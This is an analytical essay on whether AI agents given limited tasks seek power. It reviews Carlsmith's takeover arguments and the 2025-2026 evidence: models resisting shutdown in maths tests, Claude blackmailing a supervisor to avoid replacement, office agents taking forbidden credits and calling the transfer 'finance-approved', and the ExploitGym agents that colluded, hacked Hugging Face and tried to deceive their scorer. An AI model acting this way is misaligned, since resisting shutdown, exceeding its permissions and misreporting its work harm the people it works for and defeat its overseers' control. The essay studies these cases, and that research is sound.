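Suppose training has a 1 per cent chance of giving a system a goal that would lead it to try to seize power. If developers train 100 systems independently, they should expect about one dangerous system, and the other 99 may help to stop it. If they instead train one system and make 100 copies, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 are dangerous; otherwise none are.

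Copying can raise or lower the risk, depending on how many systems a successful bid for power requires. If a bid requires more than half of them, copying raises the chance that enough are dangerous from practically zero to 1 per cent. If a single system could succeed alone, copying lowers the chance that at least one is dangerous from 63 per cent to 1 per cent.

Having many copies of a system also creates more opportunities to seize power. Suppose a system would try to seize power in only one situation out of 100,000, where doing so takes little effort and the risk is low. One copy that does 1,000 jobs will probably never encounter such a situation, but a million copies doing one job each will encounter about ten.

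Carlsmith notes that copies of an AI system are very likely to be similarly aligned, and that this probably also holds to some extent for later versions and for systems that other companies train by similar methods. But copies wouldn't necessarily work together. Each might want power only for itself, like clones of a selfish person, and developers could monitor communication between them.

### Whether a takeover could become that easy

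Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent agent could take over the world by itself if AI capabilities improved extremely quickly. His best guess is that even a barely superintelligent system could easily get through the strongest security available when he wrote.

But he points out that it won't arrive in the world of 2025. Earlier AI systems will have had time to improve computer security, search for weaknesses and help monitor their successor. Other companies will probably have their own powerful systems. It also isn't clear how much advantage one superintelligence would have over large numbers of fast AI systems that are only somewhat more capable than people.

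These are good reasons to doubt that a single AI will gain such an advantage, but most of them depend on help from other powerful AI systems. A system meant to monitor another might cooperate with it instead, or several systems might independently stop obeying people. Carlsmith therefore thinks that unless people are very successful at restricting what AI systems can do, humanity is on course to depend on these systems not choosing to take power.

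A group of AI systems would face obstacles that a single system would not. If they had different goals, they would have to agree on how to share what they gained, and each would get less. Some might do better by making a deal with people. If they acted separately, people might have time to respond to the first attempt before the next one began.

Developers could also give some monitoring to AI systems with bounded goals. Checking a program for hidden weaknesses, or judging whether a proposed action looks suspicious, doesn't seem to require planning far ahead. A myopic system might therefore do this work well and have little use for power that another AI could offer it later.

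## 2025 and 2026: what AI agents given limited tasks have done

Giving AI agents limited jobs is a safeguard only if the agents then have little interest in power. Researchers have been able to check this since 2025, because language-model agents now do short jobs with real tools. Many do the job and stop, but some have prevented their own shutdown, taken resources that company policy denied them, or broken into outside systems while working on tasks with a clear end.

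### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, it learned that running the command again would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

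Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests cut the rate of resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, but only 2 per cent of the time when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Thorstad finds the original result unsurprising, since the models had been told to finish a task and had no reason to think a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He adds that the resistance harmed nobody, that this is one study of one task, and that most of the resistance came from Grok 4. The point about Grok 4 holds only when models were told to comply with a shutdown. Without that instruction, three models from two companies nearly always resisted, and few people think to mention shutdown when they give an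 AI system a task.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, describe a similar test at Google DeepMind. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five versions of the test and counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown.

| Version of the test | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
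| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority, and the model should keep asking for problems | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| No advance warning, but the shutdown comes after the model submits its answers | 100% |

Gemini's 93 per cent figure counts all failures to comply with the shutdown, not just sabotage. Often Gemini tried to submit its answers early, save its work or read the files involved. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable.

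Whenever Gemini didn't follow an instruction to allow shutdown, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or at least keeping its progress. In 89 per cent of these cases, the reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game might assume that the real challenge is to take it anyway.

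The last version in the table is the most informative about bounded goals. A model with a limited task should have a strong reason to resist shutdown before it finishes and hardly any afterwards. Gemini's behavior fit this pattern, as did that of o3 and o4-mini, which each complied in all 500 runs. Neither o3 nor o4-mini tried to avoid shutdown under the clarified instructions, even when they faced replacement.

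Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million jobs. The result also depends on how the instructions are worded. Palisade's clearer instructions hadn't removed all the resistance, and when the DeepMind team tried them in its version of the test, they again worked less well than the team's own. The DeepMind team therefore doesn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere.

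Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the test gives little evidence of a drive to survive. One reader objected that instrumental convergence predicts this result. On this view, a strict instruction merely outweighs the model's reason to survive in that one case, and developers can't list every harmful but useful action in advance.

One of the researchers replied that a model protecting the task a user has just given it is much less frightening than one that carries a goal of survival into every session, because people can give the first model limits along with its task. The reader thought the difference hardly mattered, because a model that concludes in each session that survival is useful will behave much like one that always had that goal.

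The experiment supports the researcher's account of this test, but the reader's worry about unlisted actions remains. The researcher conceded that a general instruction to follow the user's intent would probably not have stopped the resistance, because the model couldn't tell what the user intended.

### Blackmail to avoid replacement

Anthropic's 2025 tests put models under more pressure. In the best-known one, Claude 4 could work out from a fictional company's emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

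To check whether this was another case of a model protecting its task, Anthropic also ran a version with no assigned goal, in which the emails said that the replacement had the same priorities and performed better. Most models still resorted to blackmail. If their only goal had been to get the company's work done, they should have accepted the new system.

The models' stated reasons varied, according to a passage from Anthropic that a reader of Rajamanoharan and Nanda quotes. Some models didn't believe the new system would have the same priorities. Others reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Some simply asserted that "Self-preservation is critical" or invented a rule that permitted self-preservation. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up.

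Gemini, o3 and o4-mini accepted replacement in the DeepMind test, so the prospect of replacement isn't enough by itself to cause resistance. But those models had clear orders to comply and no compromising emails to use. Anthropic's scenario also resembles a thriller, with a secret, a villain and a deadline, and a model trained on fiction might continue it as one. The blackmail is the strongest evidence here of resistance without a task, but it comes from the kind of test where it is hardest to rule out that the model was acting out a story.

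### The same temptation in seven jobs

Models are less likely to be role-playing in a more ordinary setting. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office jobs, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one job, the agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It could follow the procedure by reducing the service and requesting more money, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts included using someone else's account to get more computing power and disabling the controls that would shut a machine down.

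The researchers ran every model three times on each job under eight conditions, 1,680 runs in all. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent. The rate depended heavily on whether the shortcut was useful. These are the results for six of the conditions, with some counts worked out from the percentage differences in the study:

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Policy forbids the shortcut | 4 |
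| Policy forbids it, and success is critical | 4 |
| Policy is vague | 14 |
| Policy allows it | 17 |
| Policy allows it, but it wouldn't help | 1 |
| Policy forbids it, but the approved procedure can't succeed | 37 |

Stressing the importance of the job made no difference, but making it impossible to complete honestly raised the rate from about 2 to 18 per cent. This fits the earlier argument that hard tasks give an agent more reason to acquire resources. When the shortcut was allowed but useless, the models almost never took it, which is evidence against the idea that they simply take whatever is available.

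In the blocked condition, agents in the other 82 per cent of runs didn't necessarily decide to accept failure, because some may not have found a way to use the shortcut. But some agents clearly did accept failure. When the approved ways of covering the budget shortfall left 500 credits uncovered, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished, while GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and said that finance would sort it out later.

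All seven jobs were short and had a definite end, but three of them produced 73 of the 86 cases. Cases occurred in about 10 per cent of the runs on those three jobs and 1.4 per cent of the runs on the other four. Two jobs gave the agent a chance to interfere with a shutdown to keep a machine or a training run going, and only one of them was among the three. So knowing that a job is limited or involves a shutdown isn't enough to predict what an agent will do.

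The results also varied by model. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3 per cent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it in 168 runs each. In a small follow-up on the three worst jobs, with the approved procedure blocked, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the policy, a clear limit in the instructions, and an official way to report the problem each cut this to 4 of 18.

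The researchers judged that 83 of the 86 cases were attempts to complete the job. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the approved procedure first, and in 69 it had opened a document setting out the limits before it crossed them. Some agents then misdescribed what they had done, for example by calling an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no coherent planning against the user's interests, but they caution that a record of conduct can't establish a motive and that short jobs in a simulated office leave little room for long plans.

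### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents with a limited task did far more damage when hundreds of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a target program using one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents had instructions to use only that flaw and a warning that other methods would count as failure. Each had one problem to solve and a fixed budget.

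OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research published an outside analysis the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). They estimate that about 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. Most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

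The trouble began with impossible tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that the specified flaw cannot be used to break into 30 to 40 per cent of the targets. On 8 July some agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, discovered that they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents eventually joined in, and they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

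Within hours the agents had worked out the hidden data for their tasks. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI checked only the answer. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that a scorer would also examine how they got the data, so they spent the next few days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. On 11 July about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, hoping to find records that would help.

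Bostrom's paperclip agent keeps working because it can't be sure it has succeeded. The ExploitGym agents resembled it, except that they thought they would probably fail. Their task was capped, since a pass was worth the same however they got it, and their budget was limited. Neither limit restrained them, because they didn't know they already had what they needed.

METR had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

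- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it.
- 89 wanted a solution or records of other attempts.
- 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login details.
- 25 were following another agent's assignment.
- 21 wanted to help their peers or strengthen the group.

Early accounts, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, gave the second reason, stealing solutions, as the main one. METR thinks learning about the scorer mattered more, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. The researchers had no time to check the labels carefully, but the messages also support their reading, because most of the group's earlier projects were about deceiving the scorer.

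### What the attack reveals about the agents' aims

The attack shows that an agent can pursue a narrow aim by very broad means. Most of the 100 agents aimed to get infrastructure or login details, which are resources in the ordinary sense. They generally recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's records also aimed to tamper with the record of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, their stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer, not to hide from people.

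Some of the agents' behavior doesn't fit a purely selfish interest in passing. Agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances but might help the others. One with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run for the group, then agreed after others urged it to. Many of the volunteers, though, thought they had little to lose because they believed they had already spoiled their own attempts. Another agent, which still hoped to pass, dropped a similar experiment minutes before submitting because it might endanger its own result.

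These sacrifices are evidence against a strong wish for personal survival. They are weaker evidence against a lasting collective aim, since the other copies could still pursue it. But helping the group also served the task, because all the agents were trying to deceive what they believed was the same scorer, and a method that one found could help hundreds of them.

An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so nobody saw what the agents would have done with their access once passing the test no longer mattered. Some agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems on 13 July, and METR doesn't know whether they used it. If the agents had kept collecting access that was useless for any test, that would have suggested a goal beyond the task.

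The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI set its scope, which left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove confidential details. The researchers couldn't question the main model, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the records. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. One reader of the report's online version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued that such an arrangement shouldn't be called independent.

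It is also hard to estimate from the incident how often agents behave this way. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 used the board. If it spread the tasks evenly, thousands of agents had impossible ones. Those that didn't use the board may have accepted failure, cheated in some other way or never found the messages. At least one agent found the messages but refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious.

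The Decoder reports that Anthropic had disclosed similar cases of agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent more incidents as agents become more capable. The problem therefore isn't confined to one company, but we can't tell from these cases how often it occurs per job.

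### Four explanations

Four explanations could account for this behaviour. An agent might resist shutdown or take resources because this helps with its current task. Training might have given it a habit of doing so, whether or not it helps. It might be playing a part it knows from stories about AI. Or it might have a lasting wish for power that it would pursue in any job. More than one could be true of the same agent, but they lead to different predictions:

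| Change in the situation | Pursuit of the task | Learned habit | Imitation of stories | Lasting wish for power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task is finished | Stops | May continue | Depends on the story | Continues if it seems safe |
| The resource is useless for the task | Ignores it | May take it | Depends on the story | Takes it if useful later |
| Dull wording replaces a dramatic scene | Little change | Little change | Misbehaves less | Little change |
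| Honest conduct is enough to succeed | Behaves honestly | May still misbehave | Depends on the story | Behaves honestly until a good opportunity comes |

Most of the evidence can be explained by models trying to complete their tasks. Models accepted shutdown once they had submitted their answers, and they left permitted resources alone when these were useless. In the office jobs, they broke the rules most often when they couldn't succeed honestly. The Hugging Face agents' interest in the scorer also fits this explanation. It doesn't easily explain Anthropic's blackmail cases, in which the models had no assigned goal.

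A learned habit is most plausible for the Hugging Face agents. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May, and one researcher told METR that training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. A reader of the online version added that training almost never lets agents ask for clarification, let alone rewards them for it, so they may have learned to keep going instead. Agents in small games have also kept collecting keys and shields that were no longer useful. In the office jobs, agents almost never took useless shortcuts, which counts against a general habit of taking resources but not against a habit of persisting.

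The imitation explanation fits the blackmail scenario best. Imitation may also have affected how the Hugging Face agents talked, since they urged one another to honour commitments and make sacrifices. One reader noticed parallels with a LessWrong story in which agents use emotional language to press others to sacrifice themselves. These parallels don't show that the models learned from the story. Another reader suggested a direct test: train copies of a model on the METR report with and without praise for the agent that refused, and see whether the praise makes refusal more common.

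There is little evidence that AI agents have a lasting wish for power. But a far-sighted agent that wanted power would also comply in the small tests described here, because resisting would gain it almost nothing and might expose it. Good behaviour in a maths quiz is therefore much stronger evidence against a habit of resistance than against a long-term plan to gain power. It would be more telling if an agent accepted a lower score to keep access it could use in later, unrelated jobs, or if it did this only when it believed nobody could find out.

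An experiment based on the Hugging Face case could distinguish between several of these explanations. Researchers could recreate the test in a sealed environment and convince half of the agents, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the answer. Agents that care only about passing should submit the answer and stop. If many kept collecting login details, researchers could check which kinds they took. Taking only the kinds that training had rewarded would suggest a habit, whereas the agents might instead take whatever would be most useful to them later. Outside researchers can't try this on the model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and barred even its own researchers from accessing it.
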